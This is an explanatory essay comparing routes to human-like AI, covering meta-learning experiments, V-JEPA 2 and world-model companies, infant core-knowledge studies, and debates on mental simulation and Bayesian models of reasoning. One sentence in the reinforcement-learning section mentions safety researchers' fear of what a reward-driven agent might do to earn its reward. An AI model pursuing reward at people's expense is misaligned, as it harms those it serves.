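Botvinick and colleagues also defend pretraining. A 2016 network could draw plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once, but Lake and colleagues had objected that it needed extensive pretraining first. Botvinick and colleagues reply that BPL depended on its designers' own "pretraining", since they drew on years of experience when they decided to describe characters as pen strokes. This is a fair point about how to count the knowledge a system starts with, but it matters less to an engineer, who has to supply the idea of a stroke only once and may find that less work than training.

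The DeepMind group also accepts built-in assumptions, as long as they are very general, such as convolution. Another of its examples is a network designed around objects and the relations between them. The network learned how physical systems move and could then handle systems with numbers of objects it had not trained on. Lake and colleagues had proposed this kind of test. However, designing a network around objects already builds in a good part of what they wanted.

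Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, disagree more deeply. They reject explicit symbols combined by rules because they think such symbols handle the subtle effects of context badly. They also say that choosing start-up software by hand for each task "avoids the hard question" of where it came from. Evolution is unlikely to have supplied it for handwriting, which people invented recently. Lake and colleagues could answer that knowledge of strokes comes from a much older understanding of hand movements, but they would still need to explain how people turn that understanding into expectations about letters.

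Hansen and colleagues concede that neural networks then did not learn like people either, since the DQN started every Atari game from scratch. They suggest training networks on many related tasks. People learning chess also predict their opponent's moves, explain positions and hear a teacher's comments on single moves, so they learn many things from one game. Hansen and colleagues propose training networks to follow written instructions, use a teacher's comments and explain their own behaviour. Companies later refined LLMs in a broadly similar way.

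### Practising how to learn

Both replies present meta-learning as very promising. It has two loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts a network's weights over thousands of small tasks. In the inner loop, which covers a single task, the network has to infer the answer from a few examples in its input. If "dax" means red in one task and blue in the next, memorising its meaning doesn't help, so the network can reduce its error only by getting better at inferring meanings from examples.

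*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that this training gives the network something like a Bayesian prior without anyone writing down a probability for each rule.

Brenden Lake, the first author of both the 2017 article and the BPL paper, went on to test how far this can go. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks lack systematic compositionality. A child who knows "skip" and "backwards" can understand "skip backwards", and they saw no reason why a network should be able to. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared a network with 25 people on instructions in an invented language. The correct response to each instruction was a row of coloured circles:

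| Instruction | Response |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green and "lug" gives blue, and "kiki" swaps them to give blue, green, red, green. People studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then responded to 10 new instructions.

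The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. It had trained on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules, and the rules in the test were not among them.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Responses exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Exactly right when the response was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

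The close match in the top row is partly deliberate, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human errors into the training answers about as often as people made them. They wanted to model people's mistakes as well as their successes. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right. A symbolic model that started with the correct rules and the same error tendencies predicted people's responses about as well as the network did, so this experiment does not show that people learn the way the network does.

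The effect of meta-learning is clearer on a standard test of commands such as "jump around right twice", in which the system has seen "jump" only once, on its own. The error rate was 99.27% for a transformer with ordinary training and 0.22% after meta-learning. But when a test required longer responses or more complex sentence structures than those in training, the meta-trained network got every answer wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the training tasks, but will not enable a standard network to generalize beyond them.

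*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) interprets that failure in two ways. If people can compose ideas in ways unlike anything they have practised, the network is a poor model of them. But human compositionality might also depend on long practice with similar problems. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that some network could compose ideas. To refute them, a training method would have to produce the ability reliably, and the paper finds several examples where the meta-trained model still fails.

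Lake is a leading advocate of built-in structure, yet he and Baroni got this result from a network with no symbolic parts. The structure came from the program they wrote to generate the 100,000 sets of rules. They accept that children do not learn by solving thousands of grammar puzzles. They suggest that children might get a similar benefit from constantly meeting new words and combining them with familiar ones, but the experiment did not test this.

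### Predicting without pixels

In LeCun's proposal, the network learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary video, so researchers don't have to write the tasks. This is difficult because much of any video is unpredictable. If a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, a network that has to predict each pixel with the least squared error will average the two outcomes and show a faint leaf in both places. A video generator can avoid this blur by picking one outcome, but it still has to generate the details of every leaf.

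A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the hidden part instead. One network, the encoder, turns each patch of video into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and another network predicts the embeddings of the missing patches. Training can then keep what is predictable, such as the path of a thrown ball, and drop the position of each blade of grass. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained Meta's version to minimise this error over the hidden patches:

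error = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

- x is the video with some patches missing, and y is the full video.
- E is the encoder, and P is the network that makes the prediction.
- m marks where the missing patches belong.
- Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which supplies the right answers.
- ‖ ‖₁ means adding up the sizes of the differences. If the prediction is (0.6, 0.2) and the answer is (0.5, 0.4), the error is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

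If the system gave every patch the same embedding, its predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, training sets the weights of the copy Ē to a running average of the encoder's weights instead of adjusting them by gradient descent. Gradient descent therefore cannot directly move the target embeddings towards the predictions.

The encoder trained on more than a million hours of video, which would take about 114 years to watch without a break. Assran and colleagues then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, along with records of how the arms moved. This predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and a movement, so the robot can use it to plan:

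1. Encode the current camera picture and a picture of the goal.
2. Predict where many possible sequences of movements would lead.
3. Choose the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, make the first movement, then look again and repeat.

With this method, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved unfamiliar objects, even though none of the training video came from those laboratories and nobody had defined a reward. This is good evidence that a network can learn a usable world model mostly by watching. But the tasks were short, and people supplied the intermediate goals. Moving a cup also does not show that the model has learned that hidden objects still exist, which other researchers have tested separately.

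### Learning from reward, and generating worlds

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants machines to learn by acting and earning rewards. In self-play, an agent competes against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaZero, which Silver worked on, learned chess this way, without studying any human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. According to Transformer, he is betting that the same kind of learning can produce superintelligence without human data to imitate.

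This fits the learned-abilities route only loosely, because Silver is aiming for superintelligence and does not require the agent to think like a person. Chess also suits self-play unusually well because the rules are exact, simulating a game takes very little compute, and everyone agrees who won. An agent learning to run a hospital would have none of these advantages, and some safety researchers fear what it might do to earn its reward. V-JEPA 2 doesn't need a reward, but someone still has to give it a goal.

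Sutton, whose Bitter Lesson supporters of scaling often cite, also favors learning from experience. He co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also expects that the world will always be far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

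Other companies train networks to generate the simulator itself. The user gives the network a description or a picture, and it produces video that responds as the user moves around. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released to testers in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. In one experiment, a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them.

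People can see at once when a generated world goes wrong, and robots could practise in it. But a convincing picture does not guarantee correct physics. World Labs, which makes such systems, wrote that Genie 3 and one of its own models show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Assran and colleagues say that researchers who use generated video to control robots have often measured how good the video looks rather than how well the robot plans, perhaps because generating video for every possible plan takes so much computation.

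### What the companies have shown

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 with no product and no research results of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its vice-president, Michael Rabbat, said in September that it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises his remarks from TechCrunch. V-JEPA 2, which Rabbat helped to build at Meta, remains much better public evidence for the idea than anything from AMI Labs.

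Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company has since hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom worked with him on a system that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The company had no product in July, and *Transformer* did not expect one for some time.

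World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path and can usually reconstruct a real place from two or three photographs. Such reconstruction is useful for design and robotics, but it tests knowledge of how things look more than of how they behave. In November the company put a version online that people can explore at up to 15 frames a second. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs, which was founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion in stock. The companies expect to complete the deal by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*.

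### What still divides the routes

In 2017 the DeepMind group suggested that it and Lake's group might be on "slowly converging paths", and to some extent they have converged. V-JEPA 2 has no built-in concept of an object, but its designers did build it to predict the results of actions and choose between them. Tenenbaum now says that this ability to make and use models is the main thing that has to be there from the start. He and LeCun therefore disagree less about planning than about whether a machine should also start with explicit concepts of objects and agents or can learn whatever it needs through prediction.

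Learning human abilities also requires scale, so the disagreement with scaling is mostly about what to train on. Increasing V-JEPA 2's data, size, training time and video resolution raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%, and World Labs says that Atlas improves with more compute. LeCun accepts that LLMs are getting very good at writing code but says, in remarks quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". The mathematical results of 2026 make that harder to believe for abstract reasoning, but they provide little evidence about physical skills such as picking up a cup. A fairer test of his idea would be to train one network to predict embeddings and another to generate pixels, using the same video and compute, and compare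 how well they plan in physical situations that neither has seen.

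## What infants know, and whether they are born with it

Supporters of different routes to human-like intelligence cite babies as evidence for opposing views. Tenenbaum thinks children can model the world from the start, while LeCun stresses how much they learn by watching it. Babies cannot report what they expect, so psychologists infer it, mostly from how long the babies look at things.

### What looking times reveal

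Babies, like adults, tend to look longer when something changes in an informative way. In a typical experiment, a baby watches the same scene repeatedly until its interest drops, which psychologists call habituation. The researchers then show two new scenes, one after the other, and time how long the baby looks at each. In a violation-of-expectation test, one of these scenes is impossible, and the researchers interpret a longer look at it as a sign of surprise.

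Renée Baillargeon's best-known experiment, from 1987, used a screen hinged to a table like a drawbridge. Babies first watched it swing back and forth through a half-circle. The experimenter then put a box in its path, and the rising screen hid the box. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it swung through the full half-circle, as if the box had vanished. Babies of four and a half months looked longer at the impossible swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. Without a box, babies looked about equally at the two movements. Until then, many psychologists had followed Jean Piaget in thinking that babies take most of their first year to grasp that hidden objects still exist.

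Elizabeth Spelke of Harvard began with partly hidden objects. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes experiments in which four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was behind a block. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. If the rod had stood still, the babies looked equally long at both, so they had apparently assumed nothing about the hidden part. If its two ends had moved back and forth together, the babies looked longer at the two pieces, as if they had assumed the rod was whole.

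Older babies still make mistakes that no adult would make. In an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, a toy duck and a child's shoe came out from behind a screen one at a time, on opposite sides. Ten-month-olds showed no surprise when the screen was removed and there was only one object. They looked longer at a duck and a shoe than at two identical shoes, so they had noticed that the objects differed. When there were two screens and nothing had crossed the visible gap between them, babies did look longer if there was only one object. They seem to track objects by where they move and to ignore what kind of thing each one is.

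Spelke thinks a physics engine, like the one in the block-tower model, is a useful way to picture this ability. The engine works with rough shapes and does not need an object's name or use, so it might well treat a duck and a shoe as the same shape.

### The case for core knowledge

Spelke's explanation is core knowledge, six innate systems, one each for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. They work automatically and unconsciously, as vision does, but represent things that people can't see directly, such as an object's solidity or the goal behind a movement. Adults keep these systems, and other animals share the ones researchers have looked for.

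Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, redefined "innate" after a critic found fault with her earlier definition. Under the new one, a system is innate if it already works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it applies to. Four-month-olds are weak evidence by that standard, because they have been awake for roughly 1,000 hours. Newborns are better evidence, and so are animals whose experience researchers can control.

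A newly hatched chick treats the first conspicuous object it sees as a companion. In a 1995 study by Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara, chicks that grew up with a partly covered triangle later preferred a whole triangle to one with a piece missing, although they had never seen the covered part. A 2006 study found that human newborns also perceive a partly hidden rod as whole if it jumps rapidly from place to place instead of sliding. Earlier tests had suggested that infants take months to acquire this ability, probably because those tests required better motion perception than newborns have. These findings are good evidence that some understanding of objects comes before much visual experience, but perceiving a rod as whole is much simpler than predicting when a tower will fall.

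Experiments on depth perception show how an ability can appear late without being learned. In the 1950s and 1960s, Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues placed animals on a platform with a shallow step on one side and an apparent cliff on the other. Invisible glass covered both sides and kept the animals from falling. Rats raised in the dark avoided the cliff the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark walked onto both sides at first, but began to avoid the cliff within days, as their vision improved. They cannot have learned this from falling, since the glass had held them every time.

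Spelke also suggests how a brain could represent objects before it has seen any. In fetal mice, cells in the eye produce patterns of activity like those that vision will later produce when the animal moves. She speculates that similar activity might simulate solid objects moving and colliding. If so, innate knowledge would be harder to distinguish from learned knowledge, because the brain would in effect be training on data it had generated itself, much as a robot's network can be trained in a simulator before the robot moves.

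### Other explanations

A longer look shows that a baby noticed some difference, but not which difference it was. Critics of the drawbridge experiment suggested that babies might prefer the full swing because it involves more movement, or because it was familiar and they had not yet tired of it. The test without a box is evidence against the first explanation. It is weaker evidence against the second, because a box gives babies more to take in and so might keep them interested in the familiar movement for longer.

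In their commentary on Spelke's book, Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler objected more broadly to its "rich interpretations based on lean 'looking-time' behaviors". Spelke replies that studies of what babies reach for support all the findings about objects that she cites, and that experiments on young animals use walking and other actions. She adds that the knowledge she credits babies with is abstract but hardly rich, since it does not distinguish a duck from a shoe. Her point about reaching is a good answer to the worry that looking times mislead. It does less to show that the knowledge is innate, because babies of three months cannot yet reach for objects.

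Other critics accept that babies have the knowledge but think experience could have produced it. Vincent Reid proposed that some learning happens in the womb, from outside light. Spelke answers that rats and chicks kept in darkness before birth or hatching perceive the world at least as well as human newborns do. David Moore and David Lewkowicz count any functional change that results from experience as learning, and want researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until they have ruled it out. Spelke objects that a concussion would then count as learning and, rightly, that no experiment could rule out everything. But her evidence from animals supports claims about people only indirectly, because chicks can see and walk soon after hatching, while human babies are far less mature.

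Many of the 25 commentaries on Spelke's book argued that she had assumed too little innate structure, and only three that she had assumed too much. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) call her six systems "too confining". Their longer list of what is innate includes a universal grammar and the ability to represent small numbers exactly.

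Culture may matter even if the starting point is innate. In a 2017 reply to Lake and colleagues, Jennifer Clegg and Kathleen Corriveau accepted that children begin with the same start-up software, but argued that their culture soon updates it. Japanese, for example, has common sentence endings that mark how certain a speaker is, and Japanese children respond to them by the age of three. Children usually cannot explicitly tell "know" from "think" until four or five, according to the psychologist Lucie Zimmer, who reviews this work in her doctoral dissertation. But this gap may arise only because frequent grammatical endings are easier to learn than verbs, not because the children's ideas about other minds differ.

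### Do infants understand other minds?

Babies begin to anticipate the goals of other people's actions within their first year, and large studies have confirmed that toddlers do so. The evidence that they understand beliefs is much weaker. Researchers usually test this with false beliefs, because a child who predicts that someone will look for an object in the wrong place must be thinking about what that person believes and not just about where the object is.

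Children generally pass spoken versions of this test at around four. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy somewhere other than where she believed it was. Two years later, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first towards the place where someone with a false belief would search. Other laboratories often failed to reproduce such results, sometimes even with adults.

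ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together, tested the simpler question of whether toddlers and adults use what someone knows to predict what they will do. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, and 703 adults watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. If viewers took this into account, they should have looked towards the hiding place more when the chaser knew. The adults did, but the toddlers looked there in both cases, and more often when the chaser did not know.

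The experiment tested only whether toddlers can tell knowledge from ignorance. That should be easier than understanding false beliefs, so the result counts against claims that children this young understand them. The result is also puzzling, because toddlers who ignored what the chaser knew should have looked at the hiding place equally often in both cases. Zimmer, who worked on the study, suspects a problem with the animations, such as differences in timing between the two versions or too much to keep track of.

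Other experiments make that explanation plausible. *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 18-month-olds point more informatively when their partner lacks the information. Zimmer and her colleagues also tested 199 children at 27 months and 131 at 36 months. The children looked more at the box chosen by a character who "knows" where an object is than at the one chosen by a character who "thinks" it is there. However, this preference reversed after a narrator asked where the object was, which makes the result harder to interpret.

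Nativists, who think much of this understanding is innate, have another answer. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, accepts that the evidence is fragile but argues that most of the tests, such as those showing a stranger looking for a toy, gave toddlers little reason to care what anyone believed. Beliefs matter more when one person's actions affect another. For example, someone who throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it is being cruel if they know what is inside, but is making an honest mistake if they think the bag is empty.

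Woo's experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months were about helping. A character wanted one of two toys, each in its own box, and someone swapped the toys while that character was away. Two other characters then each opened a box. If these two had seen the swap, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that now held the wanted toy. If they had not, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be, and who had presumably meant to help. The design cleverly separates intentions from outcomes, but the sample is much smaller than those of ManyBabies, and the conclusion needs its own large replication.

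The most famous experiment on helping shows the need. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a character struggling to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and 26 of 28 babies (93%) then reached for the helper. ManyBabies repeated the test in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that the analysis included 567 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, out of 1,018 tested, and that 49.34% preferred the helper. Even if only half of the 567 saw the version with a climber, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so a preference anything like the original 93% would have been obvious.

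Hamlin was also the senior author of this study. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* quotes Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, warning against concluding at once that the original finding was wrong. The article suggests that the standardised presentation, identical in every laboratory, may have changed how babies engaged with the characters. That is possible, but a preference that disappears when the presentation changes would be a poor foundation for learning about people in ordinary life.

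Spelke's theory does not depend on the helper result. She thinks babies probably learn moral evaluation, because it depends on intentions, and different intentions can lead to the same visible action. Someone who pushes a climber uphill may want to help, or may just want the climber out of the way. She also points out that a baby who prefers the helper might only see it as better at getting things done. This leaves less of intuitive psychology innate. On her account, babies are born understanding that people act efficiently towards goals, but they may have to learn why people help or harm others.

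### Early, innate or foundational

Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, separated several questions that arguments about babies tend to treat as one, including what comes before experience, what stays the same as children grow and what is universal across cultures. The argument about AI involves three claims about physical and social understanding: that it comes early, is innate and is foundational, meaning that later learning depends on it.

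None of these claims implies the others. The cats began avoiding the cliff only after days in the light, but they had not learned to do so by falling. A newborn's grip on anything that touches its palm is both early and innate, but nobody thinks arithmetic depends on it. An ability could also be foundational without being innate, if babies learned it in their first few months and used it from then on.

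There is strong evidence that infants understand some things about objects and goals early. The evidence that such understanding is innate is good for a few basic facts about objects, but poor for understanding beliefs and for moral judgement. The claim that later learning builds on this early understanding is harder to test, because researchers cannot raise a child without a concept of objects to see what else goes wrong.

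Some of the most direct evidence comes from studies of number. Newborns can roughly match the number of things they see to the number of sounds they hear, if the numbers are as different as 4 and 12. Later in life, people with a more precise sense of approximate number tend to be better at mathematics, and damage to the brain region involved impairs mental arithmetic. But Spelke also reports that mathematics lessons sharpen this sense, so either ability could be improving the other. Short exercises that train the sense have had some positive effects on mathematics. This is more direct support for the claim that mathematics builds on the sense, but it doesn't show that children could not learn mathematics another way.

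Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, rely on the foundational claim and leave the question of innateness open. They argue that language models are unreliable because their complex skills do not rest on simple ones. Their evidence includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which understood intentions nearly as well as people do but failed at a kind of perspective-taking that children can manage by age three. The same result could count against them, because it suggests a machine can acquire at least some of the later skill without the earlier one.

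Lake and colleagues' argument depends on these early abilities being a foundation for later learning. Evidence that the abilities appear early helps their case, because an ability that came late could not support much learning. Their argument does not depend on the abilities being innate, and they left that question open. Spelke and Blass (2017) went further in their reply, *Intelligent machines and human minds*, and wanted AI systems to start with human core knowledge. Tenenbaum's 2026 essay also relies on innateness, but studies of what babies know about rods and boxes do not directly test the general capacity for modelling that he has in mind.

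Innateness still matters to engineers because it suggests how hard it could be to build a network with the same knowledge. If babies learned about objects in 1,000 waking hours, a network with the right training method might need little more experience than that. If evolution had to supply the knowledge, a network starting without it might need far more experience, or a long search through possible designs. Either way, engineers would not know from this whether a machine trained on most of the internet needs to learn in the same order as a child.

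## Whether adults reason by simulation, theory and probability

Even if babies start life with some understanding of objects, adults may reason quite differently from the block-tower program. Supporters of the structured route generally assume that adults run mental simulations of physical events, that their knowledge forms theories, and that their reasoning roughly follows Bayes' rule. Critics have attacked all three assumptions, often by pointing to mistakes that a mind that worked this way should not make.

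### Conclusions that need no simulation

Someone who drops a coin into a bottle, screws on the cap and carries the bottle upstairs knows that the coin is now upstairs. They don't need to know the shape of the bottle, the route or how the coin bounced. A physics engine needs such details to run, so it would have to use assumed values and simulate many versions. Even then, the results would show only that the coin had stayed inside in every run so far. The conclusion follows directly from the rule that solid things don't pass through closed containers.

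In *Causal generative models are just a start* (2017), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus reply to Lake and colleagues that a model of a physical situation can be a set of constraints, with no physics engine. They say that many inferences about other people also work without a detailed causal model. They don't offer a full alternative, and they call it a mystery how people reason so reliably from so little information.

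This objection limits the simulation theory more than it refutes it, because Battaglia and colleagues had already allowed that people sometimes use rules of thumb. Mistakes in situations that people could easily simulate are a bigger problem for the theory.

### An error that counting should prevent

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, who cares about social justice and opposes nuclear weapons. 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

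Anyone who judges probabilities by counting simulations should never judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. If a ball gets hit and then lands on grass in 40 runs out of 100, it must land on grass in at least 40 runs, even if the simulations are inaccurate.

In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues tested this with an experiment that Davis had conceived. Sixty people watched clips, each under a second long, of a sphere dropping towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards the sphere's path. They estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. At another point they saw the same clip, or its mirror image, and estimated the chance that the cannonball would both hit the sphere and the sphere would end up on the grass. A later experiment showed other scenes to 100 more people.

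| Scene | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Average estimate for the outcome plus the extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere lands on grass (after a hit) | 37.4% | 44.7% |
| Ball lands in bucket (and collides with another ball) | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| Ball lands in tube (and hits a backstop) | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Tower stays up (and a certain block has a stated weight) | 40.0% | 44.8% |

In the first experiment, 72% of participants gave the double event the higher average. In an experiment with 180 people, two other wordings of the question made no detectable difference, so participants probably did not misread "and". However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new physical tasks but not in others.

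### Simulations with parts left out

Researchers who favour mental simulation accepted the finding and changed the model. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, suggest that people save effort by simulating only what seems relevant. A question about the cannonball makes them simulate it. A question that mentions only the sphere sometimes doesn't, and then they picture the sphere falling as if nothing were flying towards it. If s is the probability that someone includes the cannonball, their estimate becomes:

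P(grass) = s × [P(hit) × P(grass | hit) + P(miss) × P(grass | miss)] + (1 − s) × P(grass | miss)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sphere starts above the hole and the cannonball has a 60% chance of hitting it. A hit sends the sphere onto the grass 80% of the time, and without a hit it gets there 5% of the time. The chance of a hit followed by grass is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and the total chance of grass is 48% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%. Someone who forgets the cannonball 13% of the time will on average estimate the chance of grass at 0.87 × 50% + 0.13 × 5%, or about 44%, which is below 48% and so produces the fallacy.

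The model also predicts where the fallacy should disappear. If the sphere starts above the grass on the side nearer the cannonball, a hit could knock it into the hole, so forgetting the cannonball makes grass seem more likely. Bass and colleagues showed 60 people 15 scenes with different starting points and cannonball paths. Across all 15, people rated the double event 5.9 points lower on average, as logic requires. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points higher. With s set to 0.87, the model's predictions for the difference had a correlation of 0.91 with people's answers.

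That is a good result for a model with one adjustable number, but it is stronger evidence that people forget the cannonball than that they simulate. The model's probabilities for a hit, and for grass after a hit or a miss, came from the participants' own ratings, so it explains how people combine those judgements but does not show that they made them by simulating. A person using rules of thumb could overlook the cannonball too. Leaving out an object also does not explain the tower result, because picturing the tower without the block would not give a useful answer. People might have assumed one weight for the block and ignored the other possible weight, but Bass and colleagues did not test this.

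The simulation theory risks becoming impossible to disprove, because someone can always explain people's mistakes by proposing another shortcut. The best protection is to propose a shortcut that predicts a particular pattern of errors. Video games, for example, often compute collisions from rough outlines of objects, even when the picture on the screen is detailed. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar bias in people, which random noise would not produce. They seem to fill in the hollows of an object and so expect a hollowed shape to collide earlier than it would.

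Many researchers now expect that adults use a mixture of methods. According to *Chain of Time* (2025), people probably combine several kinds of computation, including simulation. This is plausible, but the theory is incomplete until someone can predict which method a person will use for a given problem.

### Recordings from the brain

It is hard to tell from people's answers how they reached them, so some researchers have looked for simulation in the brain. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, by Pramod, Cohen and colleagues, found that regions in the frontal and parietal lobes carry information about whether a scene is stable, across different kinds of scene. *Decoding predicted future states from the brain's "physics engine"*, a 2025 study from the same group, reported that these regions also carry information about collisions that have not happened yet.

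Brain scans are too coarse to show whether the brain updates an object's position moment by moment, but electrodes can come closer. Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, trained monkeys to play a version of the video game Pong in which the ball disappears behind a barrier and the player has to intercept it on the other side. They recorded 1,889 neurons in two monkeys. From the neurons' combined activity, they could estimate the ball's position about as well when it was hidden as when it was visible. The estimates correlated 0.97 with the ball's horizontal position and 0.83 with its vertical position. The horizontal correlation is weaker evidence of tracking than it looks, because horizontal position depends closely on how much time has passed. The vertical correlation is harder to explain without some form of tracking,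 and the signal remained after the researchers allowed for eye and hand movements.

In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (November 2026), Bougou, Pramod and colleagues reported similar recordings from people. Two paralysed men had electrodes implanted in a parietal region for a trial of brain–computer interfaces. One watched videos in which a cylinder rolled towards a bowl or a cube flew towards a mug, and either hit it or missed. About 400 milliseconds before contact, the activity of neurons that had responded more to physical scenes than to control tasks already differed between hits and misses. At that point, a decoder trained on one kind of video could predict the outcome of the other with about 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

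These recordings are strong evidence that brains represent physical events ahead of time or out of sight, but they don't show how. A neuron could signal a coming collision because the brain has simulated the object's path, or because it has learned that things heading straight for a bowl tend to hit it. Bougou and colleagues leave open whether the brain calculates step by step, and their single-neuron data come from one man. The monkey data provide better evidence of continuous tracking, but following one ball is much easier than working out how ten blocks will fall. Researchers also don't yet know whether people need these regions for physical reasoning, as the Vision Sciences Society's *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* (2026) points out.

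### Theories or fragments

Lake and colleagues describe intuitive physics and psychology as theories, in which a few general concepts explain many observations. In *Theories or Fragments?* (2017), Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford replied that people's knowledge is too sparse and contradictory to form such theories. They think people store particular examples and adapt them to new cases.

People overestimate how much they can explain. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how a device worked. This is a problem for the view that adults have detailed theories of how things work. It is less of a problem for intuitive physics, since a person who can't explain a flush toilet may still predict very well what a falling cup will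 do.

People's inconsistent answers to physics questions are better evidence that their knowledge consists of fragments, because someone with a single theory of motion should answer equivalent questions the same way. Many people expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving. Mary Kaiser and colleagues found in 1986 that people did better when asked about water leaving a curved hose, although both the ball and the water travel straight.

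Lake and colleagues answered that even fragments of knowledge have causal structure. Someone who knows that pressing the handle releases water into the bowl has a small causal model, even if they don't understand how the rest of the toilet works. This is a fair answer, but a theory is useful partly because it applies the same principles everywhere, and this account loses that advantage. Wong and colleagues move further from a general theory by proposing that people build a small model for each situation. Researchers still dispute whether the fragments are small causal models or remembered examples.

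People's mistakes alone may not reveal whether they are using a theory, a simulation or fragments of knowledge. Many people think that an object dropped from an aeroplane will fall straight down, when it actually keeps moving forward as it falls. Psychologists have often taken this as a sign of a mistaken theory of motion. Bass and colleagues suggest that people might instead be running a simulation that leaves out the object's forward speed. People could also be remembering things they have dropped while standing still, which would fit the view that they reason from fragments of knowledge.

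### Whether Bayesian models explain or only fit

The example of the wrapped box that crushed the foam bridge shows why some psychologists distrust Bayesian models. With a prior of 20%, the model put the chance that the box was heavy at 82%. A researcher could have matched an answer of 60% by lowering the prior to about 8%, or an answer of 95% by raising it to 51%. If researchers can choose the prior to fit any answer, the model's fit does not explain why people gave the answer they did.

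Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers can adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the penalties for errors until a Bayesian model fits, and that models without Bayes' rule often fit as well. A year earlier, Matt Jones and Bradley Love had objected that much Bayesian work describes what an ideal reasoner would conclude and ignores the mental processes that produce answers. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis added in 2013 that the published successes depend on which tasks researchers choose and on assumptions that change from one task to the next.

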